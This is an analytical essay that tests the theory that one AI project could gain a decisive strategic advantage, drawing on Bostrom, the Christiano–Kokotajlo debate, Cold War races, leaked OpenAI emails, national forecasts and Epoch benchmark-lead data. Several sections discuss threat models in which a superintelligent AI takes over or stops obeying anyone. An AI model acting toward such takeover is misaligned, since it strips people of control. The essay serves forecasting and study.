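Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the theory its fullest form. In his model, an AI's rate of improvement equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance").

In his worked example, outside researchers double an AI's ability every 18 months. The AI contributes more and more to the work until it reaches the "crossover", where it contributes as much as everyone else put together. If c is the outside contribution and I is the AI's ability, growth from then on follows

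dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. A thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months, and the formula gives infinity at 18 months. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, since a real system would run into physical limits before that.

The same formula gives the advantage a leader would have over a rival that followed the same path some months later. The table compares this with growth that keeps doubling every 18 months. The right-hand column gives the advantage when the leader has improved a thousandfold since the crossover.

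| Leader's head start | Advantage under steady doubling | Advantage in Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.04 times | about 40 times |
| 3 months | 1.12 times | about 120 times |
| 6 months | 1.26 times | about 260 times |

If ability doubles every 18 months, a leader who is six months ahead is always 26% better. The theory therefore requires growth that keeps accelerating, or a very short doubling time. If ability doubled every month, for example, the same leader would be 64 times better.

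Bostrom illustrates this with two projects that each take a year to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, reaching the crossover after nine months. If one project starts six months before the other, it reaches superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. He thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though their takeoffs overlapped. If the transition took decades, he would expect several projects to go through it together.

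Bostrom writes that imitation would help a rival keep up with the leader, and that a government might also tax the leader or break it up. But a project that falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's discoveries well enough to use them. Bostrom adds that an AI doing its own research would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe.

### Past technology races

To see how long leads usually last, Bostrom collected the dates of six Cold War races. The lags are his own approximate figures.

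| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
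| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Half of the lags were four months or less and the other half were at least three years, so their average would not describe any of them well.

Several of the lags depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month lag for the fusion bomb does not match the dates beside it, but it fits November 1955, when the Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one. The Soviet device tested in 1953 got most of its energy from fission. The one-month lag in human spaceflight counts Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute flight, but the United States did not put anyone into orbit until ten months after Yuri Gagarin. The dates for intercontinental missiles seem to be deployment dates. The Soviet Union led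 by about 15 months if the first successful full-range tests are counted instead.

Three of the six leads lasted longer than the six months in Bostrom's example, and none of them gave one superpower control over the other. This is only weak evidence against his theory, because missiles can't design better missiles the way AI might design better AI. The evidence is also weak because all six races were between the same two countries, which spied on each other constantly and spent whatever they thought necessary to keep up.

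Bostrom considers mathematical inventions a closer comparison with AI, since they need no new factories. In 1976 and 1978, academics discovered two of the main methods of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s but kept them secret, so outsiders could not have measured their lead at the time.

### Who would use such an advantage

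Bostrom lists several reasons why people with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. Governments rarely risk everything for a chance at much more. Many people refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit. Conquest can also be very expensive, as it would have been for the United States during its atomic monopoly.

Conspirators must also worry about one another. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Each member therefore has a reason to keep to the existing rules.

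Bostrom thinks these restraints would be much weaker for a superintelligent AI acting for itself, and he expects such an AI to be more likely than people to take over. His argument therefore supports forecasts of AI takeover more than forecasts of takeover by a few people. But it offers only limited reassurance about human takeover, because a single ruler whose AI systems obeyed only him would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

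Bostrom distinguishes the people who build the AI from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the American government decided what to do with the bomb. If officials saw superintelligence coming, he expects they would nationalise any promising project on their territory. But they might miss it, especially if it came early or if the subject had a bad reputation.

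### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano replied to Bostrom's chapter in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's reading group. He argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group gains more from selling a technology to the world than from using it alone. He added that even a group with a better method will usually do further research more slowly than everyone else combined. In his view, anyone who expects AI to give a small group control must explain why AI is different.

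He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, its budget would be equivalent to $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output, which was then roughly $80 trillion a year. With a thousandfold gain, its budget would be equivalent to $1 trillion, less than the world's military spending. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

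The estimate depends heavily on the project's size, since one that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredth of that gain. One reader objected that a project would not need to match the whole economy if it could defeat the main armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought AI was better suited to production than to war, and he expected governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets before the firm could seize theirs.

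He allowed one exception, in which a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them if the world realised that AI research was worth far more than everything else. This would have to happen quickly and take other people by surprise.

### Kokotajlo's case for gradual progress

Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted that assumption and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that one project or one AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, though he did not forecast that it would take over.

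He guessed that a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era, so a 3-year lead should be enough if progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead if it is 100 times faster. He thought AI companies could get that far ahead. Spies and careless employees are human, so he expected secrets to leak only a little faster than they do now, even if research went much faster. Companies might also be able to keep their discoveries to themselves for about five years, because investors would support them. DeepMind, for example, was then losing about a billion dollars a year.

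Kokotajlo imagined that early in the transition, the leading companies would hide their own research while still using public research. The leader might start a year ahead and see its lead fall to six months, which he thought would by then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of industrial progress. But at the speed-up Christiano had assumed, 10 to 100 times, six months would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years, so Kokotajlo's range requires progress three times as fast.

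Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. He did not think a company could do the same. A company that refused to sell its technology would have less money for chips and energy, and would lose access to the private discoveries of firms that traded with one another. In a very fast-growing economy, investors who could afford the leading project one year might be relatively poor a few years later.

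Kokotajlo accepted that this was a problem for companies, but said a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project. He also thought that progress in AI comes from a few exceptional people talking face to face, whose ideas a company can keep secret. Christiano thought it comes mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, which a project has to buy from the rest of the economy.

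Another reader noticed that the historical comparison was about countries. A country 30 years ahead has better steel, fuel, factories and weapons, but a company with AI software 30 years ahead would still have to use everyone else's hardware.

### Hoarded ideas and shared ideas

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had decided that his original argument was wrong. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

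In his model, each project makes progress by discovering ideas, which it can either publish for everyone to use or hoard. A project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones.

If every project keeps everything to itself, the leader's lead in time never changes. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first. This holds however sharply they accelerate, if each car's speed depends only on how far it has gone. Bostrom's equation has this property too, which is why a fixed lead in months could turn into such a large advantage.

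If most ideas are public, they speed up both the leader and its rival. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 new ideas a year. The rival needs three years to reach where the leader is now. If general progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only 0.3 years to close the same gap.

| Situation | Leader's extra ideas | Ideas the rival gains per year | Lead in time |
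|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 300 | 100 | 3 years |
| Just after a tenfold speed-up | 300 | 1,000 | 0.3 years |
| Three years later, if the leader adds 100 private ideas a year | 600 | 1,000 | 0.6 years |
| Needed to keep the original lead in time | 3,000 | 1,000 | 3 years |

The third row favors the leader because it leaves out any private discoveries by the rival. The leader makes roughly a tenth of its progress in-house and doubles its stock of private discoveries, but its lead in time is still far shorter than before the speed-up.

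One reader replied that dominance might depend on the lead in ideas, so a shorter lead in time need not matter. Kokotajlo thought this was possibly right and called his own model "a bit janky". On his assumptions, though, measuring the lead in ideas gives the same answer as measuring it in time. If 30 years of progress at the old rate is enough for dominance, the leader needs 3,000 extra ideas. With 300, it has a tenth of what it needs, both before and after the speed-up. Measured in time, faster progress shortens the lead it needs and the lead it has by the same factor. The leader gets closer to dominance only by adding to its hoard of ideas, which depends on how much of its progress it makes alone.

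AI could still favour the leader if research speeds up much more than spying does, because the leader could then hoard its research more easily than in the past. For this reason, Kokotajlo thought dominance was probably more likely with AI than with earlier technologies. He guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. A company might also take over its own government through lobbying and activism, without having to win a war against it.

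History still confused him. Under his model, sharing should make dominance difficult, yet he believed that rapid takeovers had happened many times and that power had become steadily more concentrated. The contradiction may be smaller than he thought. The Spaniards and the Aztecs shared no ideas before 1519, so each side had in effect hoarded everything, whereas Britain and Germany shared most of theirs. The model therefore fits both the conquest of Mexico and Britain's short lead with the *Dreadnought* fairly well, but it can't explain how Cortés kept control of his allies.

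### What the theory predicts

If one project is on its way to winning, events should look different from a world in which Hanson and Christiano are right:

| Sign | One project will win | Growth is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in time as AI takes over research | Holds or gets longer | Gets shorter as progress speeds up |
| The leader's best systems | It keeps them for its own research | It sells them widely |
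| Where the leader's progress comes from | Mostly its own private discoveries | Mostly published, bought or copied ideas |
| What a rival can do with a stolen discovery | Very little | Catch up within months |

The lead in time is the easiest of these to measure, and researchers have been able to track it for AI developers since 2023. But a short lead today is not strong evidence against the theory, because Bostrom expected the gap in ability to widen mainly after the crossover. In the fastest version, observers would have only hours, days or weeks to see the gap widen. A company may also withhold a system for safety or because it is too expensive to run, so secrecy alone does not show that it is trying to pull ahead.

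The theory doesn't specify how long a lead the winning project would need. Bostrom's example uses six months, and Kokotajlo's range runs from about four months to three years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later suggested one to three years in "The free world must prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Without an agreed figure, supporters can say that any lead that didn't produce control was too short.

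The theory also does not specify who would win. The winner could be a superpower, a company, or an AI that no longer obeys anyone. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* therefore treats the claim that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage as a separate premise in the argument that the United States must build such AI before China does. Neither Bostrom nor Kokotajlo gave a date by which the theory's predictions should have come true, or a way for outsiders to tell if a project had become strong enough to take over but had decided not to.

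## Forecasts about who would lead in AI, 2015 to 2025

Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before they helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Bostrom hadn't named a likely winner, but over the next ten years other people did, or at least described what the winner would gain. Many of their forecasts concern AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The verdicts in the table are as of October 2026.

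| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI founders | September 2017 | The head of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship" | Cannot be checked |
| Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan, Harvard researchers | July 2017 | AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons did | Cannot be checked |
| Vladimir Putin | September 2017 | The leader in AI will rule the world | Cannot be checked |
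| Kai-Fu Lee, investor | September 2018 | China will lead in two of four fields of AI within five years and draw level in a third | Cannot be checked |
| Musk | 26 December 2018 | OpenAI has no chance of relevance without a dramatic change | Condition not met |
| Musk | A few days later | OpenAI will only fall further behind Google | Failed |
| Anthropic, AI company | 2023 | Nobody will catch the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 | Not yet due |
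| Luke Sernau, Google engineer | 2023 | People will not pay for a restricted model if a free one is comparable | Failed |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and AI or a small group gains control | Not yet due |

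### The fear of DeepMind

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people probably could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The message is in *OpenAI email archives*, a collection from the two men's later lawsuit. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, has since testified that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

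In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% in two to three years, though perhaps not 50%. If he meant the chance that it would succeed by early 2019, his Brier score is between 0.01 and 0.25. But he may have meant how confident he would be by then, which no outcome could test.

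The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from a 2017 dispute over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half of the company. He proposed a board that he would control at first, with his influence falling to about 25% as the board grew. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman emailed him that this could still leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create a dictatorship, and thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same. OpenAI (2024) published the email.

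Musk had argued that his colleagues could always restrain him by leaving. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, arguing that once the company was on its way to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. Their argument concerns the fourth step towards takeover, in which someone with a large lead decides whether to use it. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. Altman eventually became chief executive.

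Sutskever and Brockman gave no date or probability, so nobody can check their forecast. Nobody can check the forecast that Shivon Zilis, Musk's link to OpenAI, sent him in February 2018 either. She saw "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and Musk doubted that he could do much about it. All of these people were competing with Hassabis, so their opinion of his intentions is weak evidence.

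They also acted on their fear. They hired Sutskever away from Google and built a rival laboratory, which made a DeepMind monopoly less likely. It would therefore be unfair to score the fear as a failed forecast just because no monopoly appeared. (Some readers of the archive think the founders made things worse by starting a race.)

The founders' technical forecasts are easier to score. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing mathematical conjecture, and programs should consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020. He also thought exclusive access to chips from Cerebras, a hardware start-up, would put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI did not get exclusive access, so the verdict is *condition not met*.

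These messages are a selected record. OpenAI published some to defend itself against Musk, and others came out through the court. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that Musk talked about his children controlling AGI, but this is one side's recollection. The trial did not settle whose account was right. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late.

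### Musk's 0% forecast

On 31 January 2018 Musk told his OpenAI colleagues that without immediate and dramatic action, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance". The next day he forwarded an email giving reasons (posted by sdan, 2024, with the sender's name removed). The sender argued that progress in AI came mainly from computing power and data, and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. The sender added that Google, then worth about $800 billion, could quickly copy anything OpenAI published and run it at larger scale.

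The sender concluded that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, Musk's car company, which might have a working self-driving system in two or three years and could pay for the research. He thought partnerships with companies such as Apple or Amazon would fail, and he saw no other option that might reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". The decade ends in January 2028, but the forecast already looks poor. By 2021 Tesla still did not have a car that could drive itself without supervision, and the sender had overlooked Microsoft, which was worth nearly as much as Google.

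Musk left OpenAI's board in February. On 26 December he put the probability of OpenAI "being relevant to DeepMind/Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources" at 0%, adding "Not 1%". He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". He also said that humanity's future was in the hands of Hassabis.

Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of becoming relevant without a dramatic change, and there was a dramatic change, so OpenAI's later success doesn't show that he was wrong. People sometimes quote the 0% as a spectacular mistake because OpenAI released ChatGPT four years later and became one of the best-known companies in the world. But OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI says that as a non-profit it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and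 more than $90 million from everyone else, so Microsoft's first investment was about seven times as large as those donations combined. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* puts Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion.

Nobody knows what OpenAI would have achieved on donations alone, so the verdict on Musk's 0% forecast is *condition not met*. If OpenAI had succeeded without a dramatic change, his Brier score would have been 1, the worst possible. Altman seems to have agreed with Musk about the money. In October 2020, Altman wrote that OpenAI could not come close to matching DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", according to Internal Tech Emails.

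Later events tested his claim about how much money OpenAI needed. Microsoft reportedly invested about $3 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and the end of 2022, or less than $1 billion a year. OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT in that time. It may have needed much more than several hundred million dollars, but it did not need billions per year immediately.

A few days after the 0% message, Musk wrote that OpenAI was not a serious counterweight to Google and "will only get further behind". He attached no condition this time, and the forecast failed. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, OpenAI looked far ahead, and Google took about a year and a half to mount a serious challenge. Musk may still have had his earlier condition in mind, however, and OpenAI's lead over Google proved temporary. Telecomlive's *When Elon Musk told Sam Altman* reports that by December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red"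 inside the company because of competition from Google's Gemini and from Anthropic.

### What countries could win

Putin made his remark in September 2017, the same month that the founders wrote of their fear of a dictatorship. He was speaking in a televised lesson that more than a million Russian schoolchildren were expected to watch at the start of the school year. A transcript of the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) contains only his opening remarks, where he talked about choosing a profession and warned of competition from countries with larger populations and better technology. The sentence about AI comes from press reports.

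Putin's other remarks about AI were less threatening. He called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, the Associated Press reported. According to GantNews, he also said that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. Russia has not become the leader, so the promise is untested. It may also have been narrower than it sounds, since Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad but does not share weapon designs.

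Two months before Putin spoke, Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a study for an American intelligence research agency. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology, and judged that it could transform national security as much as any of them. They wanted the United States to keep its technological lead, but did not forecast that whoever led in AI would rule anyone.

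Allen and Chan thought robots might let a small, advanced country field a force out of proportion to its population. They also expected some military uses of AI to be cheap, which would help weaker states and terrorist groups. No one can score their comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, because they gave no date and described only what AI could do. The war in Ukraine supports their point about cost, since Ukraine has resisted a much larger army using cheap drones, some of which can steer themselves towards a target. But these drones rely only partly on AI, and Russia has plenty of them too.

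Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China before becoming an investor there, made the most detailed forecast about countries. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that researchers had already made the main breakthrough, deep learning, in which a program learns from large amounts of data. The remaining task, in his view, was to apply it, and this required data, determined entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a helpful government. He thought China was strong in all four.

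Lee divided AI into four fields and estimated how capability was split between the United States and China:

| Field | Example | US–China split in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Recommending videos | 50–50 | 40–60 |
| Business AI | Deciding who gets a loan | 90–10 | 70–30 |
| Perception AI | Recognising faces and speech | 40–60 | 20–80 |
| Autonomous AI | Driving a car | 90–10 | 50–50 |

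Nobody can check Lee's numbers, because he did not say how to measure a country's share of capability. Some are at least plausible, though. In 2023 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in both the United States (San Francisco and Phoenix) and China (Wuhan and Chongqing). TikTok, a Chinese company's product, was so good at recommending videos that American companies copied it.

The larger problem is that ChatGPT does not fit neatly into any of the four fields. American companies clearly led in large language models in 2023, and they still have the strongest models in late 2026. Lee wrote that another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning could upset his forecast, and that Google was the company most likely to make one. Google researchers had published the transformer a year before his book came out. If the transformer counts as such a breakthrough, the condition for Lee's general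 forecast did not hold, but if it is just a better kind of deep learning, he was wrong about how much discovery was left.

Lee also cited an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with $7 trillion going to China and $3.7 trillion to North America, together 68% of the total. That estimate cannot be checked until 2030. In a 2017 newspaper article, he had warned that most other countries might become economically dependent on whichever of the two supplied their AI. Such dependence would give the supplier a lot of bargaining power, but a country with two possible suppliers could threaten to switch.

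### Two opposite forecasts from 2023

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses this sentence to illustrate the "dominance doctrine", the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

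Anthropic was trying to raise money, and a company that expects a permanent lead is attractive to investors. Its forecast is unusually easy to test because it has a date. If a company that was not among the leaders in 2026 has one of the best models in 2028 or 2029, the forecast will have been wrong. Even if it comes true, several companies might share the lead and still compete with one another.

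A few weeks later the research firm SemiAnalysis published *We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI*, a leaked memo by Luke Sernau, an engineer at Google. A moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI were losing to volunteers and academics who worked with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Meta released a model called LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it to the public within about a week. Outsiders could then adapt it cheaply with a method called low-rank adaptation. A model contains large tables of numbers, and a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million. The method trains two thin tables, for example of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and multiplies them together to produce a correction to the whole large table. The thin tables contain only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many, so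 the training fits on much cheaper hardware.

One of Sernau's examples was Vicuna, a version of LLaMA that university researchers had adapted for about $300. Using GPT-4 as the grader, they scored Vicuna's answers at about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. This was poor evidence that the gap had closed. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style, which impressed human raters, but gained little in factual accuracy or problem-solving. Vicuna also depended on LLaMA, which Meta had spent far more than $300 to train.

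Sernau's claim that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage cannot be checked by the standard used for forecasts of dominance, because he set no deadline. It held up well over the next three years. OpenAI lost its clear lead, although its main challengers were other rich companies, including Google.

Sernau also wrote that people would not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones were comparable in quality. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. People kept paying for restricted models, and OpenAI took in more than $10 billion that year. The verdict on this claim is *failed*. One reason is that R1 is much larger than the models Sernau had pictured, which could run on a laptop or a phone. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes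 at one byte each. Most people who want to use a model that large have to pay someone to run it, or use a service that someone else pays for.

### Aschenbrenner's decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought spies were more likely than volunteers to close the gap. In June 2024 he wrote in *Situational Awareness* that Chinese laboratories were at best equal to the second tier of American ones. He pointed out that Yi-34B, a model from a company founded by Kai-Fu Lee, used essentially the same design as Meta's Llama 2. He expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead by default, with better algorithms that might be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large.

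But he expected them to lose this advantage because their security was so bad. He wrote that unless this changed rapidly, American companies would leak key breakthroughs for AGI within 12 to 24 months, and China could then match them. China could also build power stations much faster than the United States. The deadline passed in June 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether the leak happened, because a successful theft might stay secret for decades, as some of the Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project did. Chinese companies have become much stronger since he wrote, but they have made and published important advances of their own, so their progress doesn't show that they stole anything.

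Aschenbrenner based his estimate of how large a lead must be to be decisive on the 1991 Gulf War. He thought the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. By the conversion Kokotajlo had used in 2019, a lead of two to three years would be enough with a tenfold speed-up, but a one-year lead would need at least a twentyfold speed-up. Aschenbrenner added that a lead of a few months could be decisive in a very rapid intelligence explosion.

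He also thought that the leader could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy used them, by finding its submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is no evidence for this part of his argument. His forecast of a decisive advantage is not yet due, because nobody has built superintelligence.

The Gulf War is also a better example of victory than of control. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it took Baghdad in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. Aschenbrenner might reply that robot soldiers and police would make an occupation much easier, and he argues that they would protect a dictator from coups and revolts. But then the leader would need a large robot army as well as better weapons.

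Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead by about two years, partly so that it could slow down for safety without falling behind. He hoped it would then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in return for limits on dangerous AI. A country in that position would have a decisive strategic advantage but choose to use only part of it.

### AI 2027 and its authors' grading

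Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a story, with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in the lead. At first its competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 the best Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, and by that autumn DeepCent is only two months behind. But by then OpenBrain's AI systems are making about a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, so two months equals almost nine years of progress at the old pace.

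OpenBrain also owes part of its lead to the government rather than to better research. In the ending where a few people end up in power instead of the AI, the president makes OpenBrain's American rivals hand over most of their computing power, which raises the company's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%.

"AI 2027" gives no probability for its whole scenario. It treats 2027 as roughly the most likely single year for very powerful AI to arrive, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. The scenario as a whole therefore can't be given a Brier score, but many of its details have dates and numbers.

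*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment published in February 2026, found that most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace, but that measurable quantities had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted speed. *AI 2027* had predicted, for example, that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems. The best published scores that summer were about 75%.

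The story has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted speed, this would take about 35 months, moving the date to about March 2028. This assumes that the delay stays proportional, which is doubtful because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. A small shortfall early on could become a much longer delay, or progress could catch up once AI did more of the research.

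The grading covers only the part of the story set in 2025, when AI is still a helpful but unreliable assistant, so it leaves out the theft of OpenBrain's model, the government's seizure of computing power and both takeovers. The grading measures how fast AI improved, and an AI could reach every benchmark score on schedule without giving its owner control over anyone.

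## How long leads in AI have lasted, 2023 to 2026

Since early 2025, the developer with the best publicly available AI model has usually been one to three months ahead of its nearest rival. Chinese companies have been six or seven months behind the leader, and the best open-weight models have been four to seven months behind. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 began in March 2023 and lasted almost a year, much longer than any lead since. These figures don't cover models that developers haven't released.

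### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To compare models over several years, a forecaster needs a measure that works for weak and strong models alike. A single test won't do, because the questions that were hard for GPT-4 are trivial for later models. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each test a difficulty D and a slope a, assigns each model an ability C, and picks the values that best fit the known scores. A model's expected score on a test is

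1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model with ten more points of ability should score about 88%. Epoch can therefore compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both tests. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released by Anthropic in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (released by OpenAI in August 2025) at 150.

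In July 2026 Epoch published a history of which models had ranked first on the index. GPT-4 ranked first for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch counted models, and in about half of the changes OpenAI was only replacing a model of its own. The release dates and scores that Epoch published with the history allow a recount by developer, up to 9 June 2026:

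| Developer in the lead | From | First model to take the lead | Days until another developer led | Days until a rival matched that first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 194 | 130 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 22 |
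| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 216 | 84 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 180 | 56 |

The lead passed from one developer to another eight times, including the change that ended GPT-4's lead. Only three developers held it: OpenAI on 662 of these 831 days (80%), Anthropic on 124 and Google on 45.

OpenAI's long spells at the top overstate how far ahead it was. It led for 216 days in 2025 because it kept releasing better models, but Elon Musk's xAI matched o3 with Grok 4 after 84 days. The last column measures a lead better because it gives the time a rival needed to catch up. The median catch-up time is 64 days.

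It is unclear who led after 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The news site ProPakistani reported that the new model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. But in the scores Epoch published with its history, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.29 to 161.00, presumably because Epoch had since recalculated the index. OpenAI released a new flagship model on 3 September. Up to that date, OpenAI led on 662 of the 917 days since February 2024 (72%) if Anthropic was ahead for the 86 days after 9 June, or on 748 days (82%) if OpenAI kept the lead.

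### How much the small gaps matter

The 0.29-point gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 is much smaller than the index's error, since Epoch's confidence interval for each model runs from about 158 to 170. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released models, which scored 155.55 and 155.85. If Anthropic's model was actually better, Anthropic led for another four weeks, and OpenAI's share of time in the lead could be as low as 69%.

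The biggest jump from one developer's model to another's was 6.6 points, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and even those two scores have overlapping intervals. Some of the changes in the lead may still be real, because the models took many of the same tests and an error in a test tends to raise or lower both scores together. Epoch thinks several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

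An average over many tests also hides large differences between them. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a later model, that model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects, and no other model in the comparison scores above 21.3%. But a competing model scores slightly higher on one rating of office work, 1800 to 1785. A company that wanted to turn a lead into control would care about particular skills, such as hacking or weapon design, and it could be further ahead in those than the average suggests.

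Bostrom's example of a winning project had a six-month head start. GPT-4's lead was almost twice as long but did not give OpenAI control over anyone. This is weak evidence against Bostrom's theory, because the theory concerns AI that does most AI research, and GPT-4 did very little. Since GPT-4, no developer has been six months ahead of its nearest rival on this measure.

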